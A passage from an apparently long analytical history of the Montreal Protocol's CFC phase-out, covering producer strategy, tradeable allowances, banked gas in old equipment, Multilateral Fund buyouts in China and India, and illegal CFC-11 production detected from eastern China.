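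This fits Stigler's theory almost exactly, since the industry wanted regulation because it would weaken a cheap rival product. Unusually, DuPont made the rival product itself.

The profit motive explains DuPont's goals better than their timing. In 1980, margins were already thin and DuPont's scientists had identified several possible substitutes, yet the company ended the research. Something else must have changed by 1986. *Ethics of Du Pont's CFC Strategy 1975–1995* (Smith, 1998) places the end of the CFC patents in the 1940s, which is too early to support the popular theory that DuPont turned against CFCs because its patents were running out.

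The threat of American regulation fits the timing well. After the ozone hole was discovered, EPA officials said publicly that only an immediate 85 per cent cut in CFC production would stop chlorine from accumulating in the atmosphere. Steed and the Alliance's director, Kevin Fay, believed that strict national rules were inevitable unless the industry acted first. In the 1970s, DuPont had seen the United States regulate alone while European companies kept selling. A treaty would bind those companies too, and DuPont's support depended on assurances from American officials that the treaty's terms would not favour them. Maxwell and Briscoe count the threat of regulation among the causes, along with the ozone hole, and it deserves at least as much weight as the profits from substitutes.

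DuPont's managers credited the science for the company's 1988 decision. One of them, Dwight Bedsole, told Congress that nobody had discussed its financial effect that week. He may well have been right, because DuPont had already made the main commercial choice when it restarted its work on substitutes in 1986. Mike Harris of ICI, a rival producer, was unimpressed by the announcement and said it had long been clear that CFCs would eventually disappear. Falkner adds that the 1988 findings were not conclusive and did not require any particular policy. Most industries that used CFCs saw the same evidence and kept defending the 50 per cent cut.

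Scientific evidence still mattered a great deal, because the EPA would have had much less support for a deep cut without the discovery of the ozone hole. The evidence probably influenced DuPont mostly by shaping what the company expected governments and customers to do next.

DuPont accepted limits on CFCs in 1986, before it had a full set of substitutes to sell. It already made HCFC-22, a related gas that does less damage to ozone, but HFC-134a, the main replacement for CFC-12 in cooling, was years from commercial production. The company did have promising compounds, a research budget that few others could match and a good idea of which rules were coming. It also had relatively little to lose, since CFCs brought in only about 2 per cent of its revenue in 1987.

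### The slower Europeans

European producers had less reason to accept limits. They still sold CFCs for aerosols, which accounted for more than half of the Community's consumption of CFC-11 and CFC-12 in 1987, and they suspected that DuPont had made a secret breakthrough in substitutes. In early 1987 their trade group accepted limits on world production, but only if they allowed some growth. Atochem opposed the treaty until the end of the negotiations. The French government, which was negotiating the limits, owned 58 per cent of Atochem's parent company, Elf Aquitaine.

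After the signing, every leading producer declared its support, and their small number made it easier to cooperate. Thirteen companies from around the world pooled their testing of substitutes for toxicity and environmental effects, so each chemical needed only one set of tests. Some also shared research, as Atochem did with Allied-Signal, but the large producers still competed fiercely to sell the substitutes, according to Falkner. DuPont and Atochem expanded production of HCFCs while developing HFCs. ICI built no new HCFC plants and told the British government that an early switch to HFCs was feasible. By the early 1990s most European governments wanted to end HCFCs sooner than the United States did, a position that roughly matched the products their companies had to sell.

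In 1994 Hoechst, the largest German producer, became the first chemical company to stop making CFCs. It had backed an eventual end to CFCs in December 1988, after a parliamentary commission called for a 95 per cent cut, and the following April it set 1995 as the target date. Greenpeace had been campaigning against the company, but its most visible protest, when activists climbed the cranes at Hoechst's Frankfurt plant, came after that decision. CFCs made up 0.5 per cent of Hoechst's turnover, and the company was already moving from cheap bulk chemicals to more profitable specialised ones.

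Hoechst and Solvay, Germany's only other producer, then wanted the same deadline for their competitors. They pressed the German government to seek common European cuts. In Brussels, Germany argued for a 1995 deadline against Britain, France and Spain, which preferred 2000. The Community proposed 1997 at the 1990 treaty talks. The United States and Japan held out for 2000, partly because DuPont doubted that 1997 was possible, and the parties agreed on 2000.

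This gave a few companies considerable influence, which Falkner attributes to their control of the technology. Governments never seriously considered running their own research programmes, so they depended on the producers to tell them which cuts were feasible and how soon. He also argues that the companies were too divided to control the outcome. European aerosol makers switched to cheaper hydrocarbons rather than the HCFCs on offer. Electronics companies learned to clean circuit boards without CFC-113, the gas in which DuPont's position was strongest. DuPont had hoped to meet up to 40 per cent of future demand for CFCs with HCFCs, but in 1990 Congress voted for an eventual ban on HCFC-22 and a tax on the extra profits from scarce CFCs. If the treaty was meant to enrich the producers, these setbacks soon undermined that aim.

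### Eleven countries and two-thirds of consumption

To take effect, the treaty had to be ratified by at least eleven countries that together accounted for two-thirds of the world's 1986 CFC consumption. Finding eleven countries was easy, since the European Community alone had twelve members. Reaching two-thirds of consumption was harder, because any group of countries that used more than a third of the world's CFCs could block the treaty by staying out.

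The United States used roughly 30 per cent of the world's CFCs, judging by American allowances of 323,000 tonnes and world output of about 1,045,000. Japanese suppliers shipped another 133,000 tonnes, about 13 per cent. If both countries had refused to ratify, the rest of the world could not have reached the two-thirds needed for the treaty to take effect. The Community's consumption was also close to a third, so it could have blocked the treaty with one more large user.

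The rule gave the largest users power over when the treaty took effect, but it also protected each of them from being bound while most of the others were not. The US Senate ratified unanimously in March 1988, knowing that American companies would not have to cut production under the treaty until most of their foreign competitors were bound too. The Community gave its formal approval on 16 December, two weeks before the treaty took effect. A country with little consumption could join or stay out without affecting the date, so the number of governments that could affect it stayed close to the number of large producing regions.

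### Permits for a handful of companies

In August 1988 the EPA turned the American quota into company allowances. EPA's *Protection of Stratospheric Ozone* (1992) explains how the system copied the treaty's definitions. A company needed one production allowance and one consumption allowance for every kilogram it made. An importer needed only a consumption allowance, and a company that proved it had exported a kilogram got a consumption allowance back. A producer with 20 kilograms of production allowances and 15 of consumption allowances could therefore make 15 kilograms, and another five if it exported five of those.

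Allowances expired at the end of each control period. Companies reported their production and imports every quarter, and the EPA checked the import reports against customs forms, which name an importer of record for each shipment. Customs brokers objected that holding the importer of record responsible made them liable for their clients' gas. The EPA kept the rule because it needed one identifiable person to be accountable for each shipment.

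Companies could also trade allowances, so those with the lowest costs could cut back and sell their unused allowances to others. From 1992, a company that sold 100 tonnes of allowances had to give up 101, so each trade slightly reduced the total.

The EPA had considered regulating factories directly, including those that used CFCs, and requiring an approved engineering plan for each. The Federal Trade Commission quoted EPA estimates that this would cost companies $227 million in paperwork and other administration in the first phase and $122 million a year after that. Tradeable allowances or similar schemes would cost them $1 million to $1.9 million at the start and at most $23.6 million a year. These schemes would cost less partly because there were only five American producers and a few importers to regulate, and partly because a company with a tonnage limit does not have to submit plans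 or test results for each plant.

The Commission's economists liked the allowances but worried that, with so few companies, a large one might hoard them to keep the price of CFCs high. It might also hesitate to introduce a good substitute, because that would reduce the value of its remaining quota. The economists recommended auctioning the allowances, so that the government would collect their value, and letting the EPA reassign any that a company hoarded. The EPA kept giving the allowances to existing producers and importers, though Congress's tax later recovered some of the windfall.

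### The last years of production

The deadlines then moved forward faster than planned. The Clean Air Act of 1990 limited American CFC production to 85 per cent of the 1986 level in 1991 and required it to end in 2000. In 1991 DuPont executives, who had once asked for a phase-out lasting decades, urged the EPA to speed up the timetable, and President George Bush brought the American deadline forward to the end of 1995. The treaty's members adopted a matching date in November 1992. Miro and Cox, writing for ASHRAE, an American engineering society, called the agreement a major victory for the heating and cooling industry because it also allowed HCFC production until 2030. They credited the Alliance's chairman in particular.

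By 1996 companies in developed countries had ended nearly all CFC production, while producers in developing countries still had years before they had to stop. DuPont had planned to stop in 1994, but American carmakers were only then starting to install air conditioners that used HFC-134a, and 140 million older cars still needed CFC-12 for repairs. After the carmakers complained, the government asked DuPont to continue for another year. DuPont held nearly half of the country's CFC allowances, so it could create a shortage by stopping early.

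## The users of CFCs and the stock left in equipment

The companies that made CFCs were few, but their customers were not, and it was mostly the customers who released the gas.

### Where the gas went

The mix of uses varied a great deal from place to place, as figures collected by McDonald show.

| Share of CFC use | European Community, 1987 | Japan, 1986 | Canada, late 1980s |
|---|---|---|---|
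| Aerosols | 51% | 9% | 9% |
| Refrigeration and air conditioning | 10% | 18% | 36% |
| Foams | 34% | 24% | 41% |
| Solvents and other uses | 5% | 49% | 13% |

The Community column covers only CFC-11 and CFC-12, the two most common CFCs, so it leaves out CFC-113. Japanese companies used about 62,000 tonnes of CFC-113 for cleaning in 1986. A worldwide ban on aerosols would have eliminated half of the Community's use of CFC-11 and CFC-12 but less than a tenth of Japan's CFC use.

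In a 1978 study for the European Commission, *Social and Economic Implications of Controlling the Use of Chlorofluorocarbons*, Kendall, Bevington and Crayston counted ten companies making CFCs in the European Community, with about 2,300 workers. The aerosol industry employed about 43,000. In 1977 it filled 1,867 million cans with 168,000 tonnes of CFCs, an average of about 90 grams a can. More than half the cans held personal products such as hairspray, deodorant and perfume, so consumers released much of the Community's CFC at home.

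How quickly the gas escaped depended on the product. *Production and Atmospheric Release*, an industry table of CFC-11 data published by the UNFCCC secretariat, assumes that spray cans release half their gas in the year of manufacture and the rest the following year. Open-cell foam, the soft kind used in cushions, loses 83 per cent in its first year. Larger refrigeration systems hold their gas for about four and a half years on average. Closed-cell insulating foam can hold it for decades.

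### Why governments limited supply

McDonald explained the treaty's design by saying that governments could not realistically monitor so many users. The British official D. M. Ambler had made a similar point a year before the treaty in a paper for a United Nations workshop, *An Assessment of the Economic Costs of Alternative Regulatory Strategies* (Ambler, 1986). The paper compared five approaches: capping production capacity, capping total consumption, taxing emissions, restricting particular uses, and requiring users to install the best practicable control equipment. Ambler wrote that enforcement is generally cheapest in an industry with few producers, and that the industries that used CFCs had more companies and sites.

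Most of the paper was about a different advantage of supply limits, which is that who gives up the gas depends on price. When supply falls, buyers bid up the price until those who value the gas least stop buying it. A ban on one use cuts off everyone who buys the gas for that use, including some who would have paid a great deal.

Suppose two industries use 100 and 200 tonnes of a gas that costs $1 a kilogram. In each industry, the keenest buyer would pay $4 a kilogram, the least keen would pay $1, and the rest are spread evenly between them. A government wants to cut use by 100 tonnes. If it bans the gas in the smaller industry, buyers there lose the difference between what the gas was worth to them and what they paid, which averages $1.50 a kilogram, or $150,000 in total. If it caps supply at 200 tonnes instead, the price rises to $2 and a third of the buyers in each industry drop out. Those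 buyers lose an average of 50 cents a kilogram, or $50,000 in total.

The cap also makes buyers of the remaining 200 tonnes pay an extra $1 a kilogram, which transfers $200,000 from users to producers. Ambler left such payments out of the comparison because they don't use up any resources, though the buyers would presumably have counted them as a cost.

A cap also has less advantage over a ban if the banned use has a cheap substitute, as most spray cans did, because aerosol makers would be among the first to stop using CFCs under a cap anyway. The stronger objection to an aerosol ban is that other uses can still grow, as they did after the American ban of 1978.

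Ambler concluded that a cap on production capacity or on overall use might work best in the long run. A capacity cap might not limit output at first, because a company with unused capacity could still produce more. The treaty limited actual production and consumption, which gave companies less room to grow.

Even with supply limited, a factory in a country outside the treaty could fill refrigerators with CFCs and sell them to members. According to McDonald, the treaty therefore required members to list products containing CFCs and then ban imports of them from non-members. Members also had to decide by 1994 whether they could do the same for goods made with CFCs but containing none, such as televisions.

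### Pressure on users as well

A British minister told Parliament in 1988 that the European Community would control the overall supply of CFCs and let the market decide how companies used them (Hansard, 1988). She said controls on specific uses were unnecessary, but she expected users to make voluntary cuts. McDonald reports that European aerosol companies agreed to reduce their CFC use by 90 per cent by the end of 1990, and that companies supplying the urethane foam industry agreed to an average cut of 60 per cent over five years.

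Other governments regulated users directly. Japan required users to reduce their emissions and gave tax advantages to businesses that installed equipment to do so. Canada proposed to ban most CFC aerosols and the use of CFCs in making food and drink containers from January 1990.

British CFC consumption halved between 1986 and 1989, according to a report described in Hansard (1990). The Montreal Protocol's first limit began only in July 1989, so it cannot have caused much of this fall by making CFCs scarce. The aerosol industry's promise to end non-essential use by the end of 1989 better explains the fall, although the industry may have made that promise partly because it expected stricter limits. The supply limit probably mattered more for refrigeration and foam, where users had no equally cheap replacement.

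### What the limits cost users

CFCs were a small part of the price of most products that contained them. Figures in Kendall and colleagues' study suggest that the average European spray can contained about 6 cents' worth of CFCs in 1978 and sold for about $1.39. If the price of the gas had tripled and the company filling the can had passed on the full increase, the can would have cost 12 cents more. These averages include cans with other propellants, so CFCs made up a somewhat larger share of the price of the cans that used them.

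Refrigeration was harder to change. Kendall and colleagues thought manufacturers could redesign most new systems to use other gases, but owners could not readily convert existing ones, which normally lasted a long time. The treaty did not require owners to convert, so a household could keep its refrigerator, and a repairer could refill it from remaining stocks or with recycled gas. The Dutch company AKZO also patented a way to stretch the supply, a blend of about 80 per cent CFC-12 and 20 per cent dimethyl ether that could go into existing equipment.

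Lieberman (2010) argues that policymakers scarcely considered consumers in the phase-out, which his Competitive Enterprise Institute paper, *The High Cost of Cool*, describes as still under way. He writes that manufacturers were rushing new cooling systems into use, in effect running a multibillion-dollar field test at their customers' expense. He expected more breakdowns and higher repair bills, and thought the phase-out might be the most expensive environmental measure yet taken.

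The institute opposes most regulation of this kind, and it was forecasting breakdowns rather than reporting ones that had happened. But Olson's theory would predict the neglect of consumers. The small cost per product helps explain why users put up little resistance, though the total cost may have been large.

### Smuggling in the 1990s

Allowing people to keep old equipment created a market for illegal gas. Older American cars still needed CFC-12, which factories in developing countries could still legally produce. Smugglers could buy it there, avoid the American tax, and undercut legal dealers.

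By the mid-1990s, CFC smuggling into the United States had become a substantial trade, with Miami as one of its main entry points. Some importers declared that their cargo was only passing through the country. Others labelled new gas as recycled, which exempted it from the production limits. Once cleaned, recycled CFC-12 is chemically the same as new, so customs officers had to rely largely on documents. Federal agencies seized shipments and prosecuted importers, some of whom went to prison. Seizures are a poor measure of the trade's size because they also depend on how hard officials look.

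Having few American producers did little to help officials stop smuggling. They could check five companies' output against their allowances, but they had to watch every port for smuggled cylinders, and a repair shop had little reason to ask why its supplier's prices were low.

### The arithmetic of banks

The bank of gas left in products changes each year according to a simple sum:

new bank = old bank + sales − emissions

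For CFC-11, UNFCCC's table gives the totals since production began, in thousands of tonnes, for the companies that reported to the industry survey.

| Use | Sold by 1981 | Released | Held | Sold by 2000 | Released | Held |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-cell foam | 894.0 | 381.8 | 512.2 | 2,553.1 | 1,654.1 | 899.1 |
| Larger refrigeration systems | 370.5 | 271.7 | 98.8 | 697.7 | 685.5 | 12.2 |
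| Aerosols, open-cell foam and other uses | 3,942.5 | 3,878.4 | 64.1 | 5,573.6 | 5,572.2 | 1.4 |

Aerosols and the other quick-release uses took most of the gas but left almost no unreleased stock. By 2000, closed-cell foam held nearly 99 per cent of the stock that remained. The foam stock had peaked at 1,077 thousand tonnes in 1992 and was shrinking slowly. In thousands of tonnes, it began 2000 at 926.9, gained 6.1 from new sales and lost 34.0 to the air, leaving 899.0, which matches the published figure to within rounding.

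In 2000, the reporting companies made 9,900 tonnes of CFC-11, while 44,800 tonnes escaped from all the CFC-11 they had ever sold. Closing all their plants that January would have prevented at most 9,900 tonnes of that year's emissions.

Ambler predicted in 1986 that, if governments banned CFCs outright, emissions from the bank would continue for some time but would be small. This was partly right, since the release in 2000 was about 15 per cent of the 295 thousand tonnes in 1986. But closed-cell foam loses only 3.66 per cent of its bank a year, so half of the gas takes almost nineteen years to escape. With no further sales, about 340 thousand tonnes of the 2000 foam bank would remain in 2026.

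These release figures are estimates, since nobody measures the gas leaking from individual refrigerators and walls. The compilers multiplied sales by assumed rates of loss, and they revised the rate for closed-cell foam after a market survey in the late 1990s. They applied the new rate from 1994 onwards and kept the 1981 figures from the Chemical Manufacturers Association's earlier survey. As a result, estimated releases from foam fall from 107 thousand tonnes in 1993 to 39.5 thousand in 1994. The compilers warn that this sudden drop is unlikely to be real, although they expect the new rate to be accurate over a longer period.

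### How much is left

Scientists can also estimate a bank by taking all the gas ever produced and subtracting the emissions they infer from measurements of the air. This avoids guessing how fast foam leaks, but because both totals are very large, a small error in either can change the result a lot. The reporting companies had made about 8.7 million tonnes of CFC-11 by 2000. If true production was 5 per cent higher, the extra 435,000 tonnes would increase the estimated bank by nearly half.

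The result also depends on how long CFC-11 lasts in the atmosphere. About 2.2 per cent of the gas in the air disappears each year if its average lifetime is 45 years, but only 1.6 per cent if it is 63 years. With the longer lifetime, less gas must have escaped to account for the amount in the air, so more must remain in equipment. Lickley, Solomon and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying contributions of chlorofluorocarbon banks to emissions*, found that, by this method, the CFC-11 bank would have been empty by 2010 with the shorter lifetime but would still have held about a million tonnes with the longer one.

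They combined the two methods. They started with plausible ranges for production and leakage, then gave more weight to the combinations that best matched measurements of the air. They concluded that companies had probably made about 13 per cent more CFC-11 between 1955 and 2016 than earlier assessments assumed, and that the banks of both CFC-11 and CFC-12 were larger than those assessments suggested. A 2018 assessment had treated the CFC-12 bank as exhausted.

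Lickley and colleagues then compared when ozone-destroying chlorine over the Antarctic would return to its 1980 level in three scenarios. It would do so in 2080 if nobody recovered the banks, in 2074 if all of them had been destroyed in 2020, and in 2067 if all of them had been destroyed in 2000. The researchers acknowledge that complete destruction is unrealistic, so the 2074 and 2067 dates show the most that destroying the banks could have achieved.

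The effect of delay is clearer in the climate figures. The banks that existed in 2000 would release the equivalent of about 34 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide over the century. About 25 billion tonnes had escaped by 2020, leaving 9 billion that governments could still try to prevent. For comparison, the European Union's Paris pledge implied a cumulative reduction of about 7 billion tonnes between 2019 and 2030.

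Later work has not settled the size of the banks. Estimates from around 2021 of the CFC-11 still in foams and chillers range from one to two million tonnes. In *Joint inference of CFC lifetimes and banks suggests previously unidentified emissions*, Lickley, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) calculated that all three major CFCs probably have shorter atmospheric lifetimes than the recommended values, which implies higher emissions. They also found that emissions from banks were falling faster than total emissions, so some of the gas must have had another source.

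Liu, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Banked CFC-11 contributes to an unforeseen emission rise*, attribute more of the rise to old products than the 2020 study did. Their model follows CFC-11 through manufacture, use and disposal from 1950 to 2100. Emissions in such a model can rise without new production, because many products may be scrapped at about the same time. The 2020 study could not explain the increase in CFC-11 emissions after 2012 from banks alone, and found that unreported production fitted the measurements better. The disagreement is partly about what happens to CFC-11 when people scrap refrigerators and demolish buildings, because there are few good records of either.

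Uncertainty about the size of the banks therefore makes cheating harder to detect. *Unfinished business after five decades of ozone-layer science and policy*, a scientific commentary, points out that poor estimates of the banks limit attempts to calculate illegal production. Emissions are also difficult to locate. Using measurements of the air, Ma, Chen and colleagues could attribute only 22.6 per cent of the world's CFC-12 emissions in 2024 to particular countries.

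### Recovery and destruction

The Montreal Protocol does not prohibit emissions of the CFCs left in equipment. National governments can prohibit them, and since 1992 American law has forbidden technicians to knowingly vent CFC refrigerants during repair or disposal. Enforcing such a rule means supervising scattered workshops and scrapyards, which the treaty's designers had wanted to avoid.

Recovery costs much less per kilogram when a lot of gas is in one place. If emptying a household refrigerator's cooling circuit costs $50 and yields a quarter of a kilogram, recovery costs $200 a kilogram. Emptying a large building's chiller might cost $1,000 but yield 500 kilograms, or $2 a kilogram. Gas is harder still to recover from foam, because it sits in millions of tiny cells and shredding the foam releases some of it. Lickley and colleagues suggest burying foam carefully in landfills, where soil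 can break down part of the gas. They also caution against removing foam that is still insulating a building, since the extra energy use could cancel some of the climate benefit.

The treaty rewarded destruction in one way, by letting countries subtract destroyed gas from their production. McDonald describes five destruction methods that Japanese researchers were developing in 1989, including incineration and treatment with very hot, pressurised water. Japan wanted to earn credits so that it could use and export more CFCs. Each tonne destroyed for credit therefore allowed someone to make another tonne, and the credit lost most of its value once customers had moved to other gases.

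Governments are still working out where the remaining gas is. UNEP's report of a 2025 treaty meeting mentions a workshop that reviewed progress on national inventories of these banks and plans for dealing with them. The treaty's technical advisers also continue to assess new ways to destroy the gas. TEAP's *Report of the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel* (2026) evaluates a method submitted by Canada that breaks the molecules apart with a jet of extremely hot, electrically charged steam, though the gas must first be collected.

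## CFC production in China, India and Korea

While American and European companies were closing their CFC plants, companies in developing countries were opening new ones. China became the world's largest producer of ozone-depleting chemicals in 1996, just as the treaty ended most CFC production in developed countries. The treaty's members then had to deal with a second group of producers, which had newer plants and mostly had no substitutes of their own to sell.

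### How production moved

Simple chemical reactions yield CFCs cheaply and at high purity, according to Ferguson, Muir and Young (1990) in *Technology Trends in CFC and Halons Replacement*. Factories make CFC-11 and CFC-12 by reacting carbon tetrachloride, a chlorine-based liquid, with hydrogen fluoride. The patents had long expired, so a new producer did not need a licence from DuPont.

In 1986, nine developing countries and thirteen others had CFC plants, according to Seidel, Ye and Andersen (2015) in *Technological Change in the Production Sector Under the Montreal Protocol*. The larger plants in developed countries made roughly 95 per cent of the world's output, but the other plants show that the know-how had already spread well beyond the big chemical companies.

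China's use of ozone-depleting substances grew by more than 12 per cent a year from 1986 to 1997, according to the World Bank (2014), so it ended the period at about three and a half times its 1986 level. In 1997 China produced 95,800 tons and used 87,600. Zhao and Ortolano, in *The Chinese Government's Role in Implementing Multilateral Environmental Agreements*, report that China imported 40 per cent of its CFCs in 1991 but only 5 per cent by 1997, when Chinese companies were exporting to South-East Asia. They put China's share of world production in 1997 at 34 per cent. Much of that share was due to closures elsewhere, since China's 95,800 tons, which included halons and solvents, would have been less than a tenth of the CFCs the world used in 1986.

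India was the second-largest producer, with four main companies. Its CFC output in 1999 was at most 22,588 tonnes, or 12 per cent of the total for developing and former communist countries, according to edie's *India gets $82 million to help get rid of CFCs*. South Korea produced less. A 2007 UNEP announcement, reposted by the Brazilian environmental group Pick-upau, put the two countries' remaining output at about 15,000 tonnes combined.

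### Why they joined

Chinese ministries disagreed about the treaty. The Ministry of Chemical Industry worried that the treaty would close newly opened plants and leave the country dependent on imported substitutes. The State Planning Commission thought China lacked the money and technology to switch. The Ministry of Light Industry, which supervised refrigerator makers, supported the treaty because it feared that trade bans would shut them out of export markets if China did not join.

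The bans therefore gave one part of Chinese industry a reason to argue against another. They worked because the countries already in the treaty bought so many of the world's refrigerators. If only a few small countries had imposed bans, Chinese exporters would have lost few sales.

The ten-year delay for developing countries made it easier for them to join. At the limit of 0.3 kilograms per person, China, with about 1.1 billion people, and India, with about 800 million, could together have used 570,000 tonnes a year, half of world use in 1986. Nobody expected them to reach that limit quickly, but their potential use was too large for developed countries to leave them out.

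China and India used this position to ask for money. According to Zhao and Ortolano, the Chinese ministries agreed not to sign until the treaty guaranteed financial and technical help, and China proposed an international fund at the first meeting of the members in 1989. Once the members created the Multilateral Fund, China ratified the amended treaty in June 1991, and India joined the following year. Because the developing world had so few large producers, two of them could negotiate terms that more than a hundred other countries then shared.

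South Korea also joined in 1992, but it did not ask the Fund for help. It exported large numbers of cars and appliances, so the trade bans may have been enough reason to join. It is therefore doubtful that every producing country had to be paid to join, though China's officials treated the money as a condition of joining.

One drawback of the timetable was that the 1999 freeze used 1995 to 1997 as its baseline, so a country that expanded production in those years got a higher limit. China overshot its own voluntary production target for 1996 by 94 per cent. Zhao and Ortolano attribute this to weak administration rather than strategy, and fast economic growth would explain much of it. The extra output raised the limit from which China later had to cut.

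Chinese officials also worried that the donors would lose interest. In December 1994 the Fund was nearly $10 million short of what it needed for eligible projects. By November 1999 the donors had paid $858 million of the $983 million they had pledged for 1991 to 1998, according to UNEP's *Report of the Executive Committee to the Eleventh Meeting of the Parties* (1999). This gave China a reason to close plants early, while the money was still available.

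### Paying plants to close

At first the Fund mostly paid for individual projects, such as converting one refrigerator factory. The World Bank, which managed many of these projects, found this approach slow and expensive. The approach also did not control national output, because one company could expand while the Fund was paying another to stop. In the late 1990s the Fund began to buy out whole industries.

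| | China | India |
|---|---|---|
| Fund approved the deal | March 1999 | November 1999 |
| Total payment | $150 million over ten years | $82 million over ten years |
| Approved for payment in 1999 | $21.8 million | $13.0 million |
| Known producers | About 37 CFC and halon factories | Four companies |
| End of CFC production | 1 July 2007 | Due by 2010 |

India asked for $250 million to end CFC production, and the World Bank estimated the cost at $179 million, according to *To fix the hole* (2000) in the Indian environmental magazine Down To Earth. India agreed to $82 million after four years of argument. The producers were SRF, Navin Fluorine, Gujarat Fluorochemicals and Chemplast. Before the agreement, the Indian government had arranged aid only for industries that used CFCs, and the producers had complained about being left out, as Business Standard reported in 1998.

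The payment works out at about $3.60 for each kilogram of India's 1999 output. Seidel and colleagues put the 1980s price of CFCs at roughly $1.50 a kilogram, so the companies received the equivalent of a little over two years' sales at that price, and they continued to sell a shrinking quantity for another ten years. Down To Earth's *A case of myopia?* called the deal a windfall. But if the World Bank's estimate was right, the companies got less than half of what closing would cost them. Outsiders cannot easily tell which view is correct, because the companies knew their own profits better than anyone else in the negotiations.

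The donors had some protection against paying twice. Seidel and colleagues explain that India could use its plants to make HCFCs but could not claim more money when those plants had to close. The Fund paid in yearly installments, and India had to keep its CFC production below an agreed ceiling. If the ceilings followed the treaty's cuts from a baseline of 22,588 tonnes, India could make about 11,300 tonnes in 2005 and 3,400 in 2007.

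China distributed part of its money by auction. Each year factories offered to close production lines at a price per kilogram, and the environment agency accepted the cheapest offers until that year's budget ran out. Suppose three factories each offer to give up 1,000 tonnes of production, at 8, 10 and 15 yuan a kilogram, and the agency has 18 million yuan. It pays the first two, and the third keeps running until another round. Zhao and Ortolano argue that competition pushes companies to bid close to their costs. But because the agency paid each winner the price it had bid, a company that expected to win had a reason to ask for more than its costs, especially if it knew its few competitors well.

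China's remaining producers needed quotas. The government reduced these each year and let companies sell them to each other or back to the state. In June 2007 it ordered the last producers to stop on 1 July and demolish their equipment by 15 August, with exceptions for raw materials and medical aerosols, according to Reuters' *China moves to outlaw CFCs* (2007). The World Bank counts six plants in this last group and says China finished the phase-out two and a half years early. Authorities had already closed 31 CFC and halon factories.

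Thirty-seven factories are many more than the United States had, but officials could still list them, agree on a price for each and check that workers had dismantled the equipment. By contrast, China's CFC users included more than 1,000 small foam companies, often owned by a township or village. Zhao and Ortolano found that these companies had received no money from the Fund, and that many did not know the Fund or the CFC limits existed.

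The government had made this harder by running the programme from Beijing. Until 1997 it left out the local environmental bureaus that normally enforced pollution rules. Industrial ministries supplied the data instead, and they had a reason to exaggerate their factories' use because higher figures could bring more money. From 1997 the local bureaus began collecting figures and inspecting companies. Even so, a list of foam makers would always be harder to keep up to date than a list of chemical plants.

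### The slowdown in 2013

By 2010 every country had reported ending CFC-11 production, except where the treaty exempted it. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported that emissions of the gas were rising.

They worked this out from air samples taken at remote sites around the world. The calculation behind such estimates is a simple balance:

emissions = change in the amount in the air + amount destroyed

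Suppose the air holds 5.5 million tonnes of CFC-11, and sunlight in the stratosphere destroys 1.75 per cent of it a year, or about 96,000 tonnes. If the amount in the air falls by 0.8 per cent in a year, or 44,000 tonnes, then emissions that year were about 52,000 tonnes. If it falls by only 0.5 per cent, emissions were about 69,000 tonnes. A faster assumed rate of destruction raises both estimates, but the gap between them stays at about 17,000 tonnes. Scientists can therefore measure a rise in emissions more reliably than total emissions, provided the rate of destruction has not itself changed. Shifting winds can alter that rate from year to year, so scientists average over several years.

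The measured decline in atmospheric CFC-11 slowed from 0.8 per cent a year in 2002–2012 to about 0.5 per cent in 2014–2018, according to the review by the treaty's scientific panel, *Report on the Unexpected Emissions of CFC-11* (Chipperfield, Hegglin and colleagues, 2021). Montzka and colleagues had estimated average emissions of 67,000 ± 3,000 tonnes a year for 2014–2016, which was 13,000 ± 5,000 tonnes above the 2002–2012 average.

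The difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had also grown, which suggested that the new source was in the north. Air takes about a year to mix between the hemispheres, so a new source in the north raises concentrations there first.

### Tracing the gas to eastern China

Scientists can't tell from a global average which country emitted a gas, so they need a station close enough to the source to measure the polluted air before it spreads. The station at Gosan, on the South Korean island of Jeju, receives air from eastern China when the wind blows from the west. Researchers use weather models to trace the path of the air behind each spike in the readings, then calculate which pattern of emissions best fits all the spikes.

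In 2019 Matthew Rigby and colleagues attributed 40 to 60 per cent of the global rise in emissions to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei, according to a summary by the treaty's Ozone Secretariat. Chipperfield and colleagues later estimated that annual emissions there rose by 7,000 tonnes, plus or minus 4,000, between 2008–2012 and 2014–2017. That would account for 60 per cent of the global rise, with an uncertainty range of 20 to 100 per cent.

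The Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a campaign group, investigated on the ground and reported in 2018 that Chinese companies making polyurethane foam were using CFC-11 illegally on a massive scale. According to EIA (2021), the first scientific findings came out the same year. A campaign group may well exaggerate the scale of what it finds, but the treaty's technical panel also concluded that insulating foam was the most likely use.

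A shortage of HCFCs may have been the motive. Many foam makers had replaced CFC-11 with HCFC-141b, and China had to freeze its HCFC production in 2013, the year CFC-11 emissions began to rise. It then had to cut HCFCs by 10 per cent by 2015, according to UNEP (2013). As HCFC-141b became scarcer, the banned CFC-11 would have looked cheaper. The dates are consistent with this explanation but do not prove it.

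Secret production was much larger than the rise in emissions, because most of the gas in insulating foam stays there for years. The Ozone Secretariat reports estimates of 40,000 to 70,000 tonnes a year for 2013–2018, two to three times the output of India's four legal producers in 1999. It also reports estimates of 10,000 to 40,000 tonnes a year for 2007–2012, so some production may have continued through the closures of 2007. Nobody has established how many plants were involved. A few large plants or many small ones could have made that much.

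Liu and colleagues' argument that old products explain more of the rise in CFC-11 emissions is harder to reconcile with the other chemicals measured over eastern China. Emissions of carbon tetrachloride, which factories need to make CFC-11, rose there from about 6,000 tonnes a year in 2011–2012 to 10,000 in 2014–2017, then fell back. Scrapping old refrigerators would not release it. But the global figures for carbon tetrachloride do not follow those for CFC-11 nearly as closely, and old products could still account for a good deal of the CFC-11 rise that nobody has located.

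### After the news came out

Meeting in Quito in November 2018, the treaty's members promised to share any data they had on illegal CFC-11 (Battesti, 2018). They also asked the scientific panel for a review, which Chipperfield and colleagues produced.

Chinese law already set tough penalties. Regulations that took effect in June 2010 required illegal plants to be demolished and set fines of about $150,000, according to the International Institute of Refrigeration's *China*. At the 1980s price of $1.50 a kilogram, a company would earn that much by selling 100 tonnes of CFC-11. Losing the plant would hurt the company more than the fine, but only if inspectors found the plant. In 2025 a Chinese official told China Daily that the government had carried out special inspections in key industries and given extra help to local enforcement teams.

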